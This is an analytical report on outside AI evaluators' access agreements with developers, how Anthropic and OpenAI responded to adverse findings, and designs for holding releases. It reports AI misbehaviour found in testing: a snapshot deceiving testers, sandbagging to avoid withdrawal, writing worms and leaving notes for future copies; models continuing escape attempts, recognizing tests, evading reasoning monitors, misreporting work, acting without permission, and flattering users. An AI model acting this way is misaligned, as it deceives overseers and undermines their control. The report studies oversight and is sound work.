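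OpenAI has agreed to provide Transluce with a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can read the models' raw chains of thought, selected alignment tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents setting out OpenAI's safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that a company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. Transluce can also run some of its own tests. OpenAI pays for the computing but not for Transluce's work. It must approve each member of the team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

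Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI is therefore obliged to provide only the access the two sides agreed at the start. But Transluce will publish what it requested, which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A refusal could embarrass OpenAI, so the company has some reason to grant requests.

Transluce has editorial control over its report. OpenAI receives the text in advance and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. If the removals meaningfully affect the conclusions, Transluce can tell readers.

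A separate clause bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is stricter than a right to redact evidence, because it also covers conclusions. If Transluce found that the internal model deceived its testers while the public models did not, its published report could describe only the public models. Readers would know about the restriction but not what Transluce had found. The clause therefore withholds from the public some of the findings that embedded evaluators are best placed to make.

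The Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive the complete, unredacted findings. Transluce first raises disagreements over access, redactions or other conditions with its contact at OpenAI, and can then escalate them to executives and the committee. If that fails, it can approach the committee directly.

This procedure could matter a great deal in a serious case, because the committee's members could not later say they had not been told. However, it covers disputes about the conditions of Transluce's work. The published terms do not require the committee to reply to a finding, publish it or hold back a model because of it. Any power to do these things comes from OpenAI's own governance, and Transluce cannot compel the committee to use it.

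Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard for minimum operating conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum. If other evaluators did the same, readers could more easily compare the restrictions on different assessments. In this pilot, Transluce uses the standard to report OpenAI's conditions and does not present it as a source of duties for OpenAI.

The pilot is also much shorter than the continuous assessment that GovAI recommends. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with broader and deeper access in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

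### Employee-level access, as promised and as signed

Amodei's September 2026 commitment was part of a proposal for every frontier developer, which Anthropic would follow whether or not others did. Altman made a similar pledge of employee-like access for OpenAI on 12 September, after new details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) compares that pledge with the agreements OpenAI announced nine weeks later.

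Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

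Von Arx also objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. She said conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Evaluators who see only what they have asked for may not know what else to ask about. The rule on approved contacts could also discourage employees from raising concerns without the company knowing.

OpenAI defended the arrangement. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on assurance for frontier models, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance in assessing safety claims. A spokesperson told NPR that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. The company also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and have a way to get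 official statements about what they learn informally.

The restrictions have some justification. An evaluator with unrestricted access to a company's messages would see trade secrets and personal matters that have nothing to do with safety, and OpenAI is admitting four organizations at once. But the agreements fall short of what Altman promised. The clearest evidence is Transluce's statement that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, because Transluce has reason to speak well of a project it has just joined.

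Apollo Research's position had also changed, at least in practice. On 29 September, it argued that meaningful external testing requires the same access as an employee has. It also said that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Seven weeks later, it agreed to work under rules that limited its access. Its announcement calls the project a pilot *towards* embedded evaluations. Apollo considered the right to explain the limits of its work publicly essential to the deal, and such explanations can help readers judge how far its access falls short of an employee's.

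Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, without mentioning Altman's pledge. He read this as a retreat from that stronger pledge, though he hoped the pilots would lead OpenAI to fulfill it. He also reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

Anthropic and OpenAI made similar pledges in the same month, so the terms they signed are a better guide to which company is more open. Anthropic has given METR's team something close to what it promised, and OpenAI so far has not. OpenAI may close the gap in 2027, and its caution may be partly due to the number of organizations it is admitting. The visible consequence of falling short to date has been criticism in the press, which OpenAI has evidently been willing to tolerate.

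Even if evaluators had the same access as employees, the developer would still decide whether to release a model. Such access is more valuable when the developer has also made commitments about its conduct, because evaluators inside the company can see whether it keeps them. In his proposal, which Gyges quotes, Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any commitment to pace AI development. Evaluators can verify such a commitment only if it is specific enough for them to tell when the developer has broken it.

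### Agreements with the US government

A government could ask for more than a nonprofit can, since it has legal powers and developers want its goodwill. But CAISI's testing agreements are voluntary, and so is the federal testing framework that the government finalised in August 2026. As of September, the government had not published the framework's text.

The framework is voluntary in that developers may decline to join, but those that join might still take on binding duties. Without seeing the text, outsiders cannot tell whether participants must respond to the government's findings or delay a release because of them.

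The government affected the timing of GPT-5.6's release when OpenAI agreed to its request to begin with a limited preview, though no publicly known duty required OpenAI to comply. Such requests may restrain developers more than a nonprofit's findings do. But complying with them reveals less about a developer's attitude to safety, because even a careless company may not want to refuse the government.

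Anthropic describes the White House Accord as a pledge by its signatories to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Under that description, a company could hire one evaluator for a narrow review, ignore the results, and still keep its pledge. Mowshowitz thought it plausible that OpenAI's November pilots satisfied the Accord. If they did, the Accord requires less access than Altman had promised.

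### Whether anyone must act on a finding

Neither the terms that Transluce has published nor the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 require OpenAI to respond to a finding or delay a release. Both may be incomplete, because OpenAI calls its excerpts illustrative and Transluce writes only that its terms "include" those it lists. The known terms of Anthropic's agreement with METR do not require Anthropic to do either. The terms of the federal framework were not public as of September, so it is unclear whether they include such a duty.

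The private agreements could contain undisclosed commitments to act on findings, but this is unlikely. A developer that had promised to hold back a model after an adverse finding would have good reason to say so, since disclosing the promise would earn it trust without adding to its obligations. It might keep the promise secret if it feared public embarrassment or a lawsuit for breaking it, but such a promise would be weak. A government has better reasons for secrecy, such as keeping attackers from learning which weaknesses it tests for.

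A secret duty to delay a release could make the public safer by preventing a dangerous one, but it would not help outsiders tell a careful developer from a careless one, because they would not know that the developer had accepted it.

The principles that OpenAI issued in September require evaluators to give developers time to fix problems before publishing their findings, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. The November protocols also provide for "responsible disclosure periods", a term from software security, where researchers who discover a flaw commonly give the manufacturer time to repair it before telling the public.

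Delaying publication so that the developer has time to fix a problem makes sense for a jailbreak, which criminals could use as soon as they read about it. It makes less sense for a finding that the developer's monitoring is poor or its safety case unconvincing, where publicity mainly puts pressure on the developer. In either case, the delay does not oblige the developer to fix the problem. Unless another term of the agreement prevents it, the developer could release the model while the evaluator is still waiting to publish.

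OpenAI has sometimes responded to evaluators with no known duty to do so. When outside assessors recommended changes to its risk tests for gpt-oss, OpenAI recorded which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the others. If a response were required, OpenAI would have to do the same after every assessment, including those whose findings it would prefer not to discuss.

Proposals for better agreements have also focused on issues other than how developers must respond to findings. The GovAI paper examines seven design questions for embedded assessments: scope, information gathering, duration, timing, terms of engagement, disclosure and escalation. Of these, escalation is the closest to a commitment to respond. GovAI describes its recommendations as a starting point.

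In the table below, "none published" means the published terms or excerpts contain no such duty. "None known" means the parties' descriptions of the agreement mention none, and "not public" means outsiders could not see the terms.

| Agreement | Admit evaluators | Let them publish | Answer findings | Wait before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract excerpts, November 2025 | No set level of access | Only with OpenAI's written approval | None published | None published |
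| Anthropic and METR, October 2026 | Yes, close to the access of Anthropic's own risk team | Yes, with redactions but no veto over conclusions | None known | None known |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research, November 2026 | Yes, within an agreed scope for four months | Yes, two reports, with redactions | None known, but Apollo can disclose a refusal to attest | None known |
| OpenAI and METR, November 2026 | Yes, for one large training run | Subject to OpenAI's publication protocol | None known | None known |
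| OpenAI and Goodfire, November 2026 | Yes, to study the inside of models | Yes, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers | None known, though OpenAI expects to use the findings | None known |
| OpenAI and Transluce, November 2026 | Yes, for six weeks, with any further access up to OpenAI | Yes, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models | None published | None published |
| US voluntary testing framework, August 2026 | Not public as of September | Not public as of September | Not public as of September | Not public as of September |
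| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Yes, a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators | None known | None known | None known |

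## What developers did when evaluators found problems

Access agreements leave developers free to ignore adverse findings, so outsiders have to judge developers largely by how they responded to past findings. The public record is short, and almost all of it concerns Anthropic and OpenAI. In most cases the developer fixed the particular problem or corrected a document, and released the model or kept it on sale. The record contains no clear case of a developer delaying or cancelling a release because of a private evaluator's finding. OpenAI delayed one model and cancelled another in 2026, but attributed both decisions to its own tests.

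### Apollo Research's advice on Claude Opus 4

In 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early development version of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. In most of the tests, Apollo told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost". None of the tests used ordinary instructions to be a helpful and honest assistant.

Apollo reported that the snapshot used strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied, and sometimes continued when testers asked follow-up questions. In some runs, the snapshot tried to write self-spreading computer worms, fabricated legal documents or left hidden notes for future copies of itself. It could also deliberately underperform when it discovered that a high score would lead to its withdrawal. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice and that the snapshot was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe.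 Apollo still advised Anthropic not to deploy it "either internally or externally".

The public knows this because Anthropic quoted Apollo's summary in the model's system card. Anthropic largely agreed with the findings, which matched what its own staff had seen. It attributed the behavior mostly to a fault it had not yet corrected, the snapshot's tendency to obey harmful instructions from whoever set it up. It also noted that the tests were artificial, with toy company names, but called the increase in deception over its previous model highly concerning.

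Anthropic kept working on the model and released a later version in May 2025, rather than the snapshot Apollo had advised against releasing. But it had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It relied on similar scenarios that it had run itself with an automated auditing tool, and believed the final model now behaved roughly like other models already in use. Its reply did not address Apollo's advice against using the snapshot internally.

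A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* found it strange that Anthropic did not hire Apollo again for the final tests after receiving such advice, but praised the system card overall and considered companies that admit no risks far worse. The criticism is fair, because Apollo had already built the tests and repeating them would probably have taken little effort, although a second bad result just before launch would have been much more awkward than the first. Anthropic may well have fixed the fault, but readers have only its own tests as evidence.

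It is also unclear whether Apollo's advice changed anything, because developers routinely replace early snapshots and Anthropic already knew about the problem. In the same system card, Anthropic disclosed another fault that it had found itself and largely left in place. If the final model believed it had already begun escaping from Anthropic's servers, it would generally continue. Anthropic added targeted fixes only very late in training. It released the model anyway because it trusted its security to stop an escape and had found that models rarely start one.

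In August 2025, after the release, another evaluator, METR, began reviewing Anthropic's assessment of sabotage risk. Anthropic let METR talk to Apollo about the early snapshot and gave it evidence about a deceptive persona that had appeared in early snapshots and about how well Anthropic's fixes had worked. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from the released model was low. This is better support than Anthropic's word alone, but the review came five months after launch and did not involve rerunning Apollo's tests.

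### Weaknesses in safeguards

UK AISI found a weakness in the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch in April 2026. OpenAI says it fixed the problem, and that its campaigns with outside testers confirmed the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. But UK AISI was unable to properly test that version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so it never confirmed the fix.

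Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. Outside testers took part in OpenAI's campaigns, but OpenAI organized the campaigns and reported their results, and the public cannot tell whether those testers would have found what UK AISI found.

OpenAI responded in much the same way to the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI found in GPT-5.6. For both models, it treated the findings as a list of specific vulnerabilities to fix. That is a reasonable way to handle individual jailbreaks, but it doesn't settle whether a model whose safeguards keep failing should go on sale.

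The US government handled a similar problem very differently that summer. Soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the government restricted access to it because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June, once Anthropic had dealt with the weakness, and the model returned to users worldwide the next day, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. The comparison is rough because the two weaknesses may have differed in severity. But Anthropic lost up to three weeks of normal sales under the restrictions, whereas UK AISI could only report its findings to OpenAI. Anthropic's compliance is therefore weak evidence of how it would have responded to the same finding from an evaluator without the power to restrict access.

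### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best-documented cases, because METR recorded how the reports changed in response to its criticism. In a risk report, a developer explains why it believes its models pose little danger, so METR was judging Anthropic's arguments more than testing its models. It did not advise against a release in any of the reviews below.

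In its review of the 2025 report, METR initially listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. After Anthropic revised the report, 9 minor and 3 significant issues remained, some of them new. In one exchange, METR asked whether training had put pressure on the models' chains of thought, since a model penalized for revealing bad intentions in its reasoning may learn to hide them. Anthropic first replied that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An evaluator who could only send prompts to the model would have had little chance of discovering this.

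#### March 2026: the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* explains that the company had planned to publish its assessment of the model's potential for sabotage only after the launch. METR began its formal review on 11 February, too late to influence the decision to launch. METR sent Anthropic a draft on 25 February, received a revised report on 3 March and published its review on 12 March, about five weeks after the launch.

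In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, though it made two major objections. First, Opus 4.6 might have behaved well in Anthropic's tests because it recognized them as tests, and Anthropic's assessment had already missed some minor misconduct. Second, Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities and relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

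After Anthropic revised its report, METR dropped two significant and six minor issues but still thought the tests of the model's alignment were not sensitive enough. Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its own experiments on covert sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR wrote in its updated review that this made it slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to suspect mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

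METR would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer working before the launch would not have had this evidence and might have reached a more critical conclusion. If the model had been dangerous, METR would have learned this from harm it had already caused.

#### May 2026: the risk of automated research

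METR next reviewed the claim in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the report's evidence inadequate and would probably have disagreed with the claim based on that evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research.

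Anthropic had again relied mainly on its staff survey. Its most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%, so a respondent who put the chance at 40% would have had to give the same answer as one who put it at zero.

Five of the 16 employees initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In its March review, METR wrote that all five had changed their answers, but further correspondence with Anthropic revealed that one had never directly done so. The accurate result, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), was that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up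 and one did not directly answer the question.

METR expected Anthropic to correct the count and wrote an updated review on that assumption, dropping one significant and one minor issue. It kept its more serious criticisms that the survey was too coarse and that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. It also doubted that employees could answer such questions accurately. Anthropic could correct the count in one sentence, but meeting the other criticisms would have required a better survey, more evidence and perhaps a less reassuring conclusion. METR suggested its improvements for future surveys, so Anthropic's later reports are a fairer test of whether it took the criticisms into account.

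Anthropic could have vetoed either of the 2026 reviews, but it let METR publish both. It removed nothing from the May review, and METR reworded only one minor issue in March. This is some evidence of openness, especially as METR had called the evidence inadequate. But METR supported Anthropic's overall conclusion each time, and it did not use its most severe rating, which is for flaws serious enough to make it reject that conclusion, in any of the three reviews. Letting METR publish a rejection would have harmed Anthropic much more.

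### When OpenAI held models back, and when it did not

In a comparable case, the warnings came from the developer's own staff. In April 2025, OpenAI was about to release an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Its automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some in-house expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, although none explicitly identified the problem as sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

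OpenAI launched an updated model that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the model three days after completing the rollout. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that launching had been "the wrong call". It promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch in future, even if its quantitative tests looked good.

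This case shows how easily good test scores and satisfied users can outweigh a vague warning. The testers were OpenAI employees, so it does not show how the company treats external evaluators. But external evaluators may often be in a similar position when they have had little time with a model and suspect a problem they cannot yet measure.

#### GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the development of GPT-6 Astra after its internal evaluations could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI's preparedness framework, its rules for managing severe risks, required the slowdown until the company had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI released the model less than four weeks later, on 3 September, at first only to a limited group of organizations. It was the first model OpenAI had classed as critical,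 meaning it could potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

OpenAI was therefore following a rule it had written before the tests. But the rule applied to OpenAI's own results, and OpenAI judged for itself when the safeguards were good enough. The cost of the delay is hard to estimate because OpenAI had not announced a release date.

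Apollo Research, an external evaluator, tested Astra before release and saw low rates of misbehaviour, but Astra often recognized that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. Transformer's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra, launched on Thursday, is the world's most intelligent* (2026) reported that OpenAI launched Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model".

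Apollo's result was an adverse finding, even though Apollo had not found Astra dangerous, because it weakened the support for a safety claim OpenAI was making. OpenAI wrote that models of Astra's class could evade its monitoring of their reasoning in adversarial tests, mostly when testers had told them to. It added that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions in its alignment evaluations. If Astra recognized that it was being tested as readily in those evaluations as in Apollo's, they are weaker evidence than they appear.

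#### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra, may be the most costly response in the record. The model was due in October 2026 and was better than earlier models at completing difficult tasks without help. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release over concerns that researchers had raised in internal testing. According to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, the model did not always tell users honestly what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead without permission or used outside tools when this might be unsafe. The model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the heading of CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

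The decision fits the promise OpenAI made after the GPT-4o launch to let deception block a release. It is evidence that the company will sometimes cancel a launch for safety. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to cancel, since customers have little use for an agent that misreports its work. It was also under scrutiny at the time because its systems had attacked Hugging Face.

Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout but argued that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, he also called for a way to determine how OpenAI had made the decision. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, added that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause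 harm. Without knowing that, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI was being unusually cautious or had little choice.

The table covers findings by external evaluators. "None known" means that public accounts mention no such advice.

| Case | Finding | Advice against release | Developer's response | Same evaluator checked the change? | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Apollo saw frequent deception in an early snapshot | Yes, for that snapshot | Anthropic released a later version | Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model | Anthropic, quoting Apollo |
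| Risk report on Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | METR found gaps in the argument, and its questions exposed a wrong answer | No | Anthropic revised the report | Yes | METR |
| Risk report on Opus 4.6, March 2026 | METR found weak evidence on alignment and capabilities | No | Anthropic revised the report | Yes | METR |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | UK AISI found a weakness in the safeguards | None known | OpenAI says it fixed the weakness | Not in the final version | Transformer |
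| February 2026 risk report, reviewed May 2026 | METR found inadequate evidence and a miscounted survey answer | No | Anthropic was to correct the count | METR reviewed the expected correction | METR |
| GPT-5.6, summer 2026 | UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round | None known | OpenAI worked to block the ones it knew about | Several rounds of tests, but no all-clear | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo could not draw conclusions about alignment from its tests | None known | OpenAI released the model | Not known | Transformer |

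### Which findings become public

Developers strongly influence which of these cases become public. OpenAI has the final say over what its system cards include about an evaluator's work, according to the Future of Life Institute, which surveyed developers in 2025. Google DeepMind did not name its outside testers, and its own staff rated the severity of the testers' findings and wrote the reports. xAI said it had commissioned outside tests but did not name the testers. The institute found no mention of external testing at Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud.

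Simply counting adverse findings would make Anthropic and OpenAI look worse than their competitors, when they may only have been more open. Anthropic did not have to publish Apollo's advice about Opus 4, and few outsiders would have known of it without the system card. A company with no recorded findings may have had good results, kept bad ones private or never allowed external testing.

Easily fixed problems are probably over-represented in the public record. A developer has more reason to approve the publication of a finding if it can report the fix in the same document. Developers also have a good security reason to keep a jailbreak secret until it no longer works, so weaknesses they cannot fix may stay unpublished the longest. A finding may also be published without its supporting evidence, as with METR's heavily redacted assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

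An outside finding that stopped a release could be especially hard to discover, because OpenAI's 2025 contract terms keep findings about a cancelled model confidential. The lack of a publicly known case is therefore weak evidence that none has occurred. It is still some evidence, because a developer that cancelled a release on an evaluator's advice could expect praise for saying so. OpenAI's head of safety systems gave an interview about the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra.

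Developers can also prevent findings by not allowing a test. Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026, which reportedly caused concern within the institute and the British government, according to Ticong (2026) in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an external review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not done so when Mowshowitz (2026) discussed it in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR later reviewed the section on automated research.

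### What a cheap fix reveals

Even a complete record would be hard to interpret if every fix in it were cheap. In the earlier worked example, a reputation for care was worth 10 to a developer and a delay cost 50. Suppose a developer loses that reputation if the public learns it ignored a finding. A careless developer will then make any fix that costs less than 10, just as a careful one would, so only a more expensive fix can distinguish them.

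Most of the recorded responses probably required little sacrifice from the developers. Anthropic edited its reports, and it would have replaced the early snapshot of Opus 4 in any case. OpenAI blocked particular jailbreaks and adopted outside recommendations about how to test gpt-oss. These changes may have made the models safer or the reports more accurate, but they do not show what either company would do if a fix meant missing a launch date.

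Invented figures can illustrate how much stronger the evidence from an expensive fix can be than the evidence from cheap ones. Suppose careful developers make 95% of cheap fixes and 80% of expensive ones, while careless developers make 90% of cheap fixes and 10% of expensive ones. An outsider initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless. If the developer then responds to five findings with cheap fixes, the outsider should raise the estimated probability that it is careful from 50% to 57%. If it instead makes a single expensive fix, the estimate should rise to 89%. If developers allow only the findings they have fixed to become public, the five cheap fixes are even weaker evidence, because every developer will appear to have fixed everything.

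The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest recorded example of a developer making a large sacrifice to fix a problem, but how much OpenAI gave up is uncertain. OpenAI said it would concentrate on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. If one of those was nearly ready, the company gave up little by skipping GPT-6.1. Companies also drop products for a mixture of reasons. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI shelved a sexually explicit version of its chatbot after employees and investors raised concerns that included risks to minors and a conflict with the company's mission, according to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot*.

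OpenAI's response to its own researchers also does not show how it would respond to outsiders. Managers may trust colleagues who know the model well and dismiss an evaluator who has had it for two weeks. But an evaluator that can publish its objections may be harder to overrule than an employee who cannot. The Opus 4 case does not settle this, because Apollo gave its advice about an early snapshot, while Anthropic still had time to change the model. The public record contains no case of a private evaluator advising against the release of a finished model with a launch date approaching.

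## Tying access to a duty to delay release

A developer could commit before testing begins to delay release if an evaluator objects to a finished model shortly before launch. The four main designs for this commitment differ in who can start a hold, what ends it and how a reluctant developer might avoid it.

| Design | What starts the hold | How long it lasts | What ends it | An easy way round it |
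|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed waiting period | Evaluators receive the model | A set number of days | The date | Start the clock with an unfinished version |
| Hold until a retest | An evaluator reports a finding that meets a written definition | As long as the repair takes | The model passes a retest | Define the finding narrowly |
| Evaluator's veto | The evaluator refuses consent, for any reason | No limit | The evaluator consents | Pick a friendly evaluator |
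| Hold with a public override | An evaluator reports a finding that meets a written definition | Until repair or override | A passed retest, or the developer's published reasons | Publish vague reasons |

The earlier worked example helps to compare them. A reputation for care was worth 10 to a developer, access cost 1 and a delay cost 50. Suppose the delay lasts ten weeks, so each week costs 5.

### A fixed waiting period

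Under the simplest design, the developer hands over the model, waits for the agreed number of days and may then release it whatever the evaluators have found. A careful developer and a careless one lose the same amount by waiting, so a developer's decision to agree or refuse doesn't show which kind it is. If the wait is one week, each loses 6 in total and both agree, but if it is two weeks, each loses 11 and both refuse.

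A delay is still useful because it gives evaluators time to work. Charnock and colleagues describe testing periods ranging from less than a week before release to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the model, fix faulty ones and run them again. They are then more likely to catch problems in a careless developer's model. A regulator that hears of a problem before release also has a chance to step in.

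European rules address time for external testing, but a developer that meets the testing standard can launch as soon as the tests are over. Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Signatories must give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. "Appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and Charnock and colleagues complain that the Code does not explain what this involves in practice.

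Other proposals specify a number of days. One from 2026, for standardised testing, would have developers send each model to an outside auditor at least a week before launch. The auditor would publish the results on launch day, so a bad result would embarrass the developer but not stop the release. The proposal does not specify how the auditor would confirm that customers get the version it tested.

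The US government has a longer window under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Participating developers give the government access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. A test of 20 business days takes four weeks, so it would fit within 30 days but not within 14.

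The 30 days are a maximum, however. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that participation is voluntary and that the government gains no authority to approve or block a launch. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether a developer had complied, because the threshold for which models the order covers is classified.

The director of the National Security Agency sets the standards behind that threshold and decides which models meet them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) proposes bringing in independent assessors from federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decisions. The proposal would add credibility to the government's judgements about which models to cover, but it would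 not turn the 30 days into a hold on release.

A developer can satisfy a waiting period with little delay to its planned launch. If the agreement counts days from first access, the developer can give evaluators an unfinished version, let the period run and supply the final model the day before launch. An agreement could prevent this by counting only from the day on which evaluators have the release version and the documents they need. The developer can also schedule the wait for weeks that it needs anyway to prepare computing capacity and marketing. This is harder to prevent, but arguably harmless, since the evaluators still get the full period for testing.

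A bigger gap is that a duty to delay release doesn't cover internal use. During the delay, the developer's staff can still use the model to write code and build its successor. The developer loses some sales but no research progress, and the delay doesn't prevent any of the harms that could occur inside the company.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research into making future models more capable. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, described this as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI systems that build better versions of themselves. Under the plan as reported, the wait starts without any outside finding, and no outside finding can extend it. Anthropic calls the wait experimental, so it has not firmly committed to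 keeping it.

### A hold that a retest can lift

In the second design, the delay depends on the test result. Before testing begins, the two sides write down which findings would block release, for example that the model helps with a listed type of cyberattack in more than 5% of attempts. If an evaluator reports such a finding, the developer may not release the model until it has made repairs and the repaired version has passed a test by the same evaluator. With Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.5, the evaluator that had found the problem never properly tested the final version. A retest clause would have required it to do so.

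The retest also greatly lowers the obligation's expected cost for a careful developer, because a false alarm ends quickly. Suppose evaluators need one week to discover they were mistaken. The careful developer faces a false alarm 5% of the time, so its expected cost is 1 + (0.05 × 5) = 1.25, compared with 3.5 if every hold lasted ten weeks. The careless developer has real faults that take ten weeks to repair, so its expected cost stays at 21.

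Clearing false alarms quickly matters most in a close race. If every hold lasted ten weeks, the careful developer would refuse the obligation once it lost more than 18 from each week of delay. If a false alarm delayed release by only one week, the developer would accept the obligation until it lost more than 180 per week.

Repeated retests can remove the advantage. Suppose the retest misses a real fault 30% of the time and the developer may try again every week. A careless developer that repairs nothing will pass after 3.3 weeks on average. Its expected cost falls to about 7.7, which is less than the value of a good reputation (10), so it signs the agreement. An agreement could limit the number of attempts or require the developer to show what it has changed before each one. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the deepest level of access, in which evaluators can examine and retrain the model,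 might suit cases where a release depends on the result.

A developer could also avoid the duty by agreeing only to a narrow definition of an adverse finding. It could promise to delay a model that helps an amateur build a biological weapon, knowing that its own model is far from capable of this, and leave deception off the list. Even a broad list of dangerous behaviours would miss a result like Apollo Research's on GPT-6 Astra, which recognized the tests so often that Apollo could draw no conclusion. To cover such cases, the agreement would have to delay release until evaluators had positive evidence of safety. Evaluators can't always provide that, so careful developers would face more delays too.

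#### Holds in European and New York law

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. These powers, which began to apply in August 2026, are closest to the second design, except that the Commission decides both when a concern is serious enough and when the developer has dealt with it. The law doesn't specify how long a restriction lasts, and the powers mainly concern models already on the European market.

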